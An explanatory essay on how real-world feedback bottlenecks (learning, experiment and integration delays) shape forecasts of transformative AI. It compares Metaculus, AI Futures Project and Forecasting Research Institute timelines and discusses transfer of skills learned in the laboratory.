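# How real-world feedback bottlenecks affect forecasts of transformative AI

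## What a real-world feedback bottleneck is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Some expect it within a few years, because AI systems have improved quickly and may soon do much of the research that improves them further. Others expect it much later. One main reason is that people must still test AI systems in the real world, correct them and fit them into organisations, and better software alone does not speed up this work.

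A process has a real-world feedback bottleneck when waiting for real-world feedback limits its speed, however fast its other inputs become. Real-world feedback is information about success or failure that comes only from acting on real people, organisations or physical systems.

### AlphaZero and the driverless car

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, got its feedback without this wait. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess from only the rules, starting with random moves and playing against itself. The rules determined the result of each game, which was scored as plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Training then adjusted AlphaZero's neural network to predict results better and choose stronger moves, and the next games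 used the adjusted network. After four hours and 300,000 training steps AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours.

DeepMind fit an enormous number of games into those few hours by using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them in parallel. It could do this because chess inside a computer is the same game as chess on a board, and losing a game uses only electricity.

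Driverless cars improve through a loop with similar steps. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the loop. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, driving there yields better data, and the data improve the software. This process took over two decades.

Part of the reason is that real-world data can be collected only as fast as the events happen. Suppose a fleet of 100 test cars each drives 200 kilometres a day, and the software makes a dangerous error once in a million kilometres. The fleet covers 20,000 kilometres a day, so the error occurs about once in 50 days. To find out whether a new version makes the error less often, an engineer has to count how many times it occurs over a long stretch of driving. If she wants a stretch in which the old version would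 have made ten errors, she has to wait 500 days, however fast her computers are.

A fleet of 10,000 cars would shorten it to five days. But errors on the road can kill people or cost money, and no company can responsibly deploy that many cars with software not yet shown to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that safety limits how much a developer can scale up from one turn of the loop to the next. They point to Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had its licence revoked and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to these failures, though they are comparing only four companies.

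Some failures also go untested because nobody thinks of them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 newsletter essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night. An engineer could easily have simulated this situation, but only after thinking of it.

Simulation has nonetheless reduced the bottleneck, though it hasn't removed it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues report that a system trained entirely by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero was, learned to drive robustly and naturalistically. It trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, a distance the invented fleet above would need about 219 years to drive. A machine can therefore learn to drive in simulation, but showing that the simulator resembles the road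 closely enough requires driving real cars and counting rare errors, so the 500 days are still needed.

### Learning, experiment and integration

People use "bottleneck" in this debate for delays that have quite different causes, and it helps to give each its own name.

A learning bottleneck is the delay that arises when an AI system can acquire a skill only from data produced by using the system in the real world. Driving is the usual example, but the problem also affects tasks such as booking a holiday. A software agent that books the wrong flight can cost a customer money and spoil the trip, so a travel company will hesitate to let it learn by making mistakes on paying customers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such tasks are far less consequential than driving, but mistakes still do enough harm to make learning from experience difficult. They add that much of what an organisation knows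 is tacit. For example, a company may never have written down how it deals with an angry customer or a late supplier. An AI system may then have to learn this knowledge separately in each industry, or even in each firm, and privacy rules may prevent firms from pooling what their systems have learned.

An experiment bottleneck is a delay that occurs because research must wait for physical or computational experiments to run. If a researcher wants to know whether a pill prevents heart attacks over five years, the direct test takes five years. AI is not behind humans here, because nobody knows the answer yet. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives drug testing and economic policy as examples, and argues that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up experiments on people quickly. A forecaster should count only the prediction in that argument, not the advice.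 An AI company that waits weeks for a training run also faces an experiment bottleneck, although no member of the public takes part.

An integration bottleneck is a delay that occurs because firms, laws and habits must change before a working system can have large effects. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. As Narayanan and Kapoor retell it, the benefits of electricity did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gave a present-day example in September 2025: air traffic control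 still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become plain.

We can tell the three apart by imagining that a flawless AI system arrives tomorrow. It would already know how to book the holiday, so the learning bottleneck would be gone. The heart trial would still take five years unless the system found a quicker measure than heart attacks that doctors could trust, and the factory would still have the wrong floor plan.

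### The four stages and the speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on four stages of technological progress: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The table gives their definitions, with examples and obstacles from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the same argument. In the slides, Narayanan calls the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation".

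| Stage | Meaning | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | New AI methods that improve what AI can do | Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Products and applications that use the methods | An AI code editor | A model may be capable of a task without doing it reliably |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the technology | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn; safety |
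| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, and firms, norms and laws may have to change with it | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation of firms; laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can build useful AI, as well as how fast hospitals, law firms and the rest of the economy adopt it. In their account, the later stages in this table feed back into the earlier ones, because developers find out what is wrong with a product when people use it. Narayanan writes in the slides, "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." He reasons that AI systems have already learned what they could from the internet and must now learn by doing.

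Second Thoughts interprets the argument to mean that the earlier stages in the table, including invention, can advance only through feedback from the later ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself applies the feedback loop more narrowly, to products and their spread. For methods, it gives separate and more tentative reasons why progress may be slow, such as herding among researchers and the cost of computing, and it acknowledges that AI-conducted research might speed up that progress. It then argues that the economic effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter repeated the point in September 2025, arguing that an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

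Forecasters can use the careful version as it stands to predict when AI will transform the economy, but they need more to predict when a laboratory will first have an AI system that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. For that, they need the strong version, or at least evidence that some of the necessary skills cannot be learned inside the laboratory. Evidence about factories and electric motors does not show that such skills exist.

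Forecasters who expect fast change have replies to both versions, several of which Second Thoughts sets out. AI systems can practise coding in the laboratory, and a system that became extremely good at it might acquire general abilities that let it pick up other work with little feedback. AI might also adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to adapt the job to earlier technologies. And if most firms hesitate, a few bold ones might adopt AI early and outcompete the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar position, that highly capable systems would learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. The review counters that robots, manufacturing and infrastructure take time to build.

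These replies mostly depend on a later system avoiding the bottleneck that limits today's systems. History is weak evidence against that possibility, since electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them, as an AI system might. But a future system would still have to demonstrate the necessary abilities, and the laboratory skills that are supposed to produce them may not carry over outside the laboratory.

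### How much a bottleneck slows the whole

A simple formula shows how much a slow part matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer speeds up a task less than one might hope. Let a process take one unit of time, and let *s* be the share of that time that nobody can speed up. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, runs *k* times faster and so takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. The new total is the sum of the two parts, and dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

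$$\text{speed-up of the whole} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

Suppose a product takes ten years to develop, including three years of real-world trials, so *s* is 0.3. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, *k* is 10, the other seven years shrink to 0.7, and the product arrives after 3.7 years. The speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If AI makes the other work a hundred times faster, the speed-up rises only to about 3.26. Even if the other work took no time, the trials would still take three years, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

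After the tenfold acceleration, the trials take up 81 percent of the remaining time, so shortening them helps far more than improving the AI. If the developer halves their length, the total falls from 3.7 years to 2.2 and the overall speed-up rises to 4.5 times, more than any improvement in the other work could have achieved.

The result depends heavily on *s*, and the 0.3 here is only an illustration. If *s* is 0.05, the same tenfold acceleration makes the whole process 6.9 times faster, and the maximum speedup is 20 times. The formula also assumes that *s* is fixed and that the trials do not overlap with the other work, but either assumption can be false. Self-play in simulation replaces some driving practice on the road, and a developer can sometimes run several trials at once. AI can also lengthen the wait if it proposes new drugs faster than hospitals can recruit patients. Anyone who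 cites Amdahl's law against a fast forecast therefore has to justify the value of *s* and explain why AI would not change it.

The value of *s* also depends on the event. Firms have to reorganise as part of a large rise in economic output, but this is mostly not a step towards an AI system that can do an AI company's own research, although waiting for training runs may be. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction in a May 2026 post in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to affect the labour market slowly, because firms have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation, but they note that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The same capability can therefore lead to one event years before another, so a forecaster has to ask which bottleneck delays the event in question, and by how long.

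## Choosing the event to forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows that two forecasts can sound opposed and both be right. In its example, one person predicts "AGI by 2030" and another predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Computer scientists usually predict when a system with certain abilities will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, while economists usually predict when its effects will appear in productivity or employment. Firms have to build the system into products and daily work between those two dates.

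The same people give very different dates when the event changes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. (A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) The same review says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview of expert forecasts, calls the gap puzzling, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The researchers may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence of how long deployment takes.

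### What the main forecasts count

Three groups supply the most recent figures. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the personal forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, and about 1,800 users answered one of its AGI questions and 1,900 the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

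The forecasters do not list bottlenecks themselves, so the last column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

| Event | Definition | Latest median | Bottlenecks on its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), April 2026; slightly earlier in August 2026 | Experiment bottleneck inside the company; possibly some learning bottleneck |
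| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game | 3 September 2027, as of 26 October 2026 | Almost none, but somebody has to demonstrate the result |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and can assemble a model car | 8 November 2030, as of 26 October 2026 | Learning bottleneck for robot skills |
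| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that a commercially available system can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100; April–May 2026 | Learning bottleneck in the slowest occupation; testing before commercial release |
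| Full automation of labour (survey of AI researchers) | AI can take over all occupations | 2116, surveyed in 2023 | All three kinds, including in physical work |

The automated coder milestone depends least on the outside world. One company has to prefer its AI systems to its human engineers, but it doesn't need customers, regulators or other firms to agree. The AI must do the whole job without human engineers, though it doesn't have to be better than them at every part. Much of the feedback also comes from running code on the company's own computers.

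That does not rule out a learning bottleneck. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that a shortage of suitable data might lengthen his timeline a little, especially where developers cannot rely fully on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group's model gave 70 and nearly 90 percent, but he lowered both figures, partly to allow for unforeseen problems. A cruder method, which assumes that progress continues at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, gives an earlier date of mid-2027 for the automated coder.

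The two Metaculus questions have similar names, but only one involves robots. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older version of Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, requires a system to pass four tests. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize competition. It must score at least 90 percent on interpreting sentences that require common sense. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

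A laboratory can run all four tests on a computer, but the conditions are still awkward to meet for reasons that have little to do with ability. A language model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and a company may see little reason to teach its best model an old Atari game. The conditions also require a single system that can, for instance, explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer cannot just join four specialised programs together.

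On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. These forecasts can still be correct because, under the question's older wording, the answer is the date on which the public first learned of the system's capabilities, even if judges decide only later that it met the criteria. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists, though others may not have updated their predictions.

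The question about the "first general AI system" requires physical robot skills. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which includes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions. The system must also assemble a scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car. A robot practising on real parts can learn only as fast as its hands move, although simulation may replace some of that practice, as it has for driving.

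80,000 Hours thinks this definition is too strict in some ways and not strict enough in others. Robotics lags behind other AI skills, so an AI system might do remote office jobs or help with scientific research and still fail to build the car. But the criteria don't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Evidence that robots learn slowly is a reason to move this forecast later, but it has little bearing on when AI will automate research inside an AI company.

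The two Metaculus medians have also moved by different amounts. On 30 October 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus user Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027, and it moved only about six weeks earlier over the following year. In the same period, the median for the first general AI system moved from June 2033 to November 2030. A report that "the Metaculus AGI forecast" has changed is therefore ambiguous unless it names the question.

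### Why "every occupation" brings in the slowest one

The Forecasting Research Institute's event leaves out robots, but it is demanding in another way. A system that outperforms strong professionals in 99 percent of non-physical occupations has not met the definition. Let $T_i$ be the date on which AI meets the standard in occupation *i*. Leaving aside the conditions on price and commercial release, the event cannot happen before

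$$T_{\text{every}} = \max_i T_i,$$

which is the date for the slowest occupation.

Suppose there are only 20 occupations, and a forecaster gives AI a 95 percent chance of meeting the standard in each of them by 2040. If the 20 outcomes are independent, the chance that AI meets the standard in all of them is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. If the same general ability determines all 20 outcomes, so that AI meets the standard in all of them or in none, the chance stays at 95 percent.

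The right answer depends on transfer, the degree to which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If transfer is strong, a system that masters law and accounting will soon master the remaining occupations, so requiring "every" occupation adds little delay. With weak transfer, the system has to learn each occupation from data specific to it, and a single occupation where mistakes have serious consequences or records are private can delay the event by years. People who agree on how fast AI is improving at coding can therefore give very different dates for the institute's event if they disagree about transfer.

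The definition does remove some other obstacles. The system may fail at up to 10 percent of the tasks in an occupation, and its performance is compared with that of professionals in 2025. Without that fixed year, the standard would keep rising. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, discusses Steve Newman's example of such a standard: the percentage of current software problems on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI solves instead of humans. Once AI can solve one type of problem, people use it for all problems of that type, leaving only the problems AI cannot solve. The percentage could therefore stay low while AI improves a great deal.

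The institute's definition also concerns what a system can do, not how widely people use it. A law that bars AI from giving psychotherapy would not in itself delay the event, but it would if an AI system could learn psychotherapy only by treating patients, or if the panel required results from real patients as proof of the skill.

### The first effect and the last job

Cotra uses two terms from logic to explain why she and Narayanan often seem to be discussing different futures. A statement with a universal quantifier covers every member of a group, such as "AI has replaced humans in every job." A statement with an existential quantifier requires only at least one case, such as "AI has had an explosive effect somewhere." In the notation above, the date when AI replaces humans in the last job is the maximum of one set of dates, and the date of the first explosive effect is the minimum of another.

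Cotra agrees that replacing every job will take a long time, because the most conservative adopters, in heavily regulated sectors such as medicine and law, set the pace. But a hospital that takes 15 years to approve an AI doctor does not delay an AI company that uses AI to do its own research. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with her that it does not delay criminals either. If licensing adds ten years in medicine, it may delay the replacement of the last job by ten years without changing the date of the first explosive effect.

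She worries most about companies that use AI almost exclusively for AI research and put little effort into products. The rest of the world would notice few effects for a while, and then large ones with little warning. In that case, slow adoption in the wider economy would not be evidence that the first explosive effect is far away.

Narayanan replies with two claims from his essay with Kapoor, about different bottlenecks. He expects slow integration to keep the effects on the rest of the world gradual whatever happens inside AI companies, and he thinks the path Cotra fears is unlikely because much of the learning has to happen through deployment. If he is right about learning, even the first explosive effect may have to wait for real-world feedback. Slow integration alone would not resolve Cotra's worry, because the early effects she has in mind do not depend on ordinary firms adopting AI.

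Cotra describes a case in which AI companies let their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan says that seeing this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. A forecaster interested in the first explosive effect should therefore give more weight to how AI companies use their own systems than to how quickly hospitals buy them.

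The automation of the last job is also a poor event to forecast because it may be hard to tell whether it has happened. As AI takes over some tasks, Narayanan expects employers to redefine jobs around what AI still cannot do. A "lawyer" in 2045 may do work that no lawyer does today, and people could argue about whether AI had replaced lawyers. It is easier to measure whether AI has taken over a given share of the tasks that people performed in a fixed year.

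### One set of beliefs, several dates

A hypothetical forecaster could give dates many years apart for different events without contradicting herself. She expects an automated coder in 2028. She thinks AI will be able to do most other office work by 2032, and regulated and physical work by 2036, because systems have to learn much of that work on the job. She expects AI to actually do most of the work later still, because firms and regulators also need time.

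| Kind of work | Share of all work | AI can do it | Time for adoption | AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5% | 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |
| Other office work | 45% | 2032 | 10 years | 2042 |
| Regulated and physical work | 50% | 2036 | 20 years | 2056 |

Her forecast for automated coding is 2028. Her forecast for AI doing most of the work in sectors that make up half the economy is 2042, because software and other office work then add up to 50 percent. For all three sectors, it is 2056. A journalist could accurately quote her as expecting a revolution within two years or in thirty years.

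The table also shows which evidence should change which answer. If she learns that firms adopt AI twice as fast as she thought, the last column becomes 2029, 2037 and 2046, but her date for the automated coder remains 2028. Suppose instead she finds that coding systems fail on large projects and moves that date to 2031. Her office-work date then changes only if she had expected automated coders to help build the systems that do office work. The table doesn't record whether she expected this, so she has to state it separately.

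Forecasters can also expect AGI without expecting the largest economic changes to follow at once. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.41 percent a year, with the middle half of the distribution between 3.38 and 11.6 percent. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so the tenfold acceleration that forecasters often use to define transformative AI would mean growth of about 30 percent. The Metaculus median for the share of the US population in work five years after AGI was 39.7 percent, compared with about 60 percent in recent years. Together, these medians imply a future in which many people have stopped working but growth has accelerated far less than tenfold. Fewer than 40 people had answered each question, so the figures are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

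### Mistakes in comparing the dates

The most common mistake is to compare median forecasts for different events. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 are about 22 years apart, but Kokotajlo's date is for the automated coder, an AI that can replace one company's software engineers. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for a later milestone, when AI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. It is therefore wrong to cite Kokotajlo's automated coder forecast as a prediction of AGI in 2028.

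Adding up medians from different questions can also mislead. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's median for the first general AI system. The robot requirement may explain part of this, and the questions also have different forecasters, with only 357 people having answered the one about superintelligence. Even without these differences, medians do not generally add up, because each one summarises a wide and lopsided range of dates.

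Forecasts can still disagree when they use the same definition of the event. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters put the chance of AI meeting the Metaculus definition that includes robots at 25 percent by 2048. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 a team of forecasters called Samotsvety put it at about 28 percent by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members had also engaged much more deeply with AI than the superforecasters, which may have given them better knowledge or a bias towards early dates.

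Another mistake is to treat a conditional median as unconditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance is 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between those points gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This is an approximation, because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but it is closer to an unconditional forecast than 2050 is.

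Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government ordered AI companies to slow down and the automated coder arrived years late as a result, the forecast would not have been wrong. The April medians are harder to interpret, because the project's documents implied that they allowed for such delays, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Predicting the actual date requires a separate estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

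Finally, people read a company's target as a forecast. According to a TechCrunch headline in October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company "will have" a legitimate AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI itself describes an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a target. A company can sensibly set a target it has only a 30 percent chance of meeting if an ambitious date attracts staff and investors or makes people work faster. It may also define success in its own way.

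Company dates are still of some use. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders know most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. In January 2025 they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, but they did not clearly define it. To use such a date, a forecaster needs to know what the company would count as success and how likely its staff think they are to achieve it on time.

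## Deciding which skills must be learned in deployment

A learning bottleneck delays an event only if the event requires a skill that AI systems cannot learn in a laboratory. Before adding years to a forecast for learning, a forecaster has to list the skills the event requires and decide where an AI system could practise each one.

### Two questions about each skill

Two questions help sort skills. Cotra asks how hard it is to collect data on a task, and Narayanan asks how much harm an error does. Narayanan uses the harm from errors to explain why, in April 2025, he found AI tools that research a topic and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web. A bad paragraph in a report does little harm if the reader catches it, but a shopping agent's mistake can waste money.

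Together the two answers determine how long practice takes. Let *N* be the number of attempts a system needs, *t* the time from the start of an attempt to its result, and *m* the number of attempts that can run at once. Then, roughly,

$$\text{waiting time} \approx \frac{N \times t}{m},$$

and the wait can never be shorter than *t*. Slow feedback makes *t* large. Costly errors keep *m* small, because nobody wants a thousand beginners making expensive mistakes at the same time.

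Cotra's illustration shows how much the delay depends on *N*. She thinks AI companies hope that after ten million practice runs on video games, a system will need only 10,000 long real-world examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. If each example takes a week and firms allow 100 at a time, ten million examples would take about 1,900 years, and 10,000 would take just under two. Her figures are only guesses, but they show how two people can agree on how slow the real world is and still disagree widely about the delay.

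Cotra and Narayanan do not place skills on a grid themselves, so the entries below are inferences from their axes.

| Skill | Collecting data | Cost of an error | Where a system can learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Easy where tests exist | Almost nothing on a test machine, high in a live system | Mostly in the laboratory |
| Mathematics | Easy where a program can check the proof | Almost nothing | In the laboratory |
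| Travel booking | Moderately hard, since prices, rules and travellers' wishes vary | A lost fare or a spoiled trip | Practice sites first, then careful use |
| Drug design | Fast for computer screening, very slow for effects on patients | Low for a failed molecule, very high for a harmed patient | Partly in the laboratory, but trials set the pace |
| Running a firm | Very hard, since results take years and have many causes | High | Mostly in deployment |

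Coding and mathematics suit a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version in which a program calculates the score by running the code or checking the proof. Training looks for the model that maximises

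$$\text{average pass rate} - \beta \times \text{distance from the original model},$$

where β determines how strongly training penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. Since the check takes little time and a failure harms nobody, *t* is tiny and *m* can be enormous.

Progress in this part of the grid has been fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AI's translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster says that by early March they had decided their January prediction about software tasks was too conservative.

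*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes a six-step purchase in which any step may fail, for instance because a website shows outdated stock. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it succeeds 26 percent of the time. The calculation assumes failures are independent and the agent never retries. An agent that noticed and repaired nine out of ten failures would raise the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 percent, and that of the whole purchase to 94 percent.

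Cotra expects something like this repair. She suspects that AI agents are unreliable because they are still bad at a couple of general skills, such as noticing their own mistakes, and that a system with those skills might not need masses of data on each task. Narayanan accepts that the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably could close quickly, but he thinks it will probably take a long time.

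Drug design involves two skills. A system can practise proposing molecules against existing data, but it has to wait for experiments to find out which ones help patients. A forecaster who already counts that wait as part of the experiment bottleneck should not count it again as a learning bottleneck.

Running a firm is also complicated by competition. Narayanan points out that success in business requires an edge over competitors, so if one copy of an AI runs a company well, rivals can use other copies and the edge disappears. He isn't convinced that "running a successful company" is a coherent capability. A forecaster can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing the year of the comparison, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. But *t* is still long, because it may take years to find out whether opening a second shop was a good decision.

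### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the most explicit argument that many skills belong in the bottom row of the table. He published it on 7 May 2026, with a warning that its claims were bombastic and often flippant. His target is the idea that once AI systems can do AI research, they will soon become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre. The argument has four premises:

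1. An AI system gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data for this practice, and for most tasks nobody has ever recorded such data.
3. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap, partly because automated researchers cannot judge success at a task they do not yet understand.
4. Some of the data come into existence only when people in a market react to what an AI system does.

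He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only after AI companies deploy their systems throughout the economy or rebuild parts of the economy themselves. A company could, for example, build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras. That would also take time and a great deal of money.

Reed largely exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company can be its own customer for these. His argument therefore has little bearing on when the automated coder arrives, but it is a reason to expect a longer gap between the automated coder and AI that matches professionals in every occupation.

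He credits much of the view to Herbie Bradley, who has set it out mainly in tweets. Bradley objects to the assumption that a system can improve inside an AI laboratory without anything from outside. He also thinks that the work available in an economy changes as AI takes over parts of it. If so, last year's recordings of accountants may not teach a system the accounting tasks it still has to learn this year.

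### Practice and transfer

Reed supports the premise about practice by pointing to how uneven AI abilities are. Systems that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam were far from able to practise law, and could lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. If each skill needs its own week of human work, there is no reason to expect the other skills to follow automatically once AI can do AI research.

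Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers the same thing from AI companies' spending on environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. An automated AI researcher would not need to know how consultants make slides, so he takes the spending as a sign that the companies expect their models to remain poor at generalising. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected strong generalisation in 2028 might still want to sell a spreadsheet assistant in 2026.

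Patel's better argument is that most work is highly specific. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they learn hundreds of such tasks without a special training process for each.

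The reply to both is that skills may transfer well, because practice on code, mathematics and games may teach general habits such as planning and checking one's work. Two experiments from 2026 test parts of this claim.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on transfer between four domains (mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases). The researchers trained models in one domain, tested them in each of the others, and calculated a minimum accuracy that statistical theory guarantees with high probability. This minimum was higher than the original model's in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped most, raising the guaranteed minimum in general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on SQL lowered the minimum in mathematics by 4 points. But a program can check the answers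 in all four domains, so the experiment does not show whether a system that practises algebra will also become better at calming an angry customer.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to that question by varying the prompts separately from the source of the reward. The prompts ranged from mathematics problems to open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier, which checks answers, or a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers by estimated quality. Improvements in mathematics and code hardly depended on either choice. Training on chat with a reward model produced nearly the same gains in mathematics as training on mathematics with a verifier. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. With a verifier, answers to open-ended questions eventually stopped improving, whatever the prompts. They kept improving only with a reward model.

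This is limited evidence against the hope that checkable tasks alone will be enough. The models were small, with about three to eight billion parameters, and wrote single answers without extended reasoning. None of them carried out a long task with many steps. The result also doesn't fully support Reed's argument, because the reward model supplied the missing signal in the laboratory, without any deployment. A system may therefore be able to practise a task there even if a program cannot check it. It remains uncertain whether the answers a reward model scores highly are the ones that work in the world.

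*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes making open-ended tasks checkable by recasting them as multiple choice, so that a program can mark the model's selection. This requires someone to already know which option is better, which is realistic for essays but much less so for business strategies.

### Missing data and faster learners

Reed thinks the internet contains plenty of writing about most tasks but few records of anyone doing them. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. For other work, he says, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, he says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game *Dominion* but doesn't play it very well.

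Reed also considers what it would have taken to teach AI to code if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing examples, and he believes that most kinds of work are in this position today.

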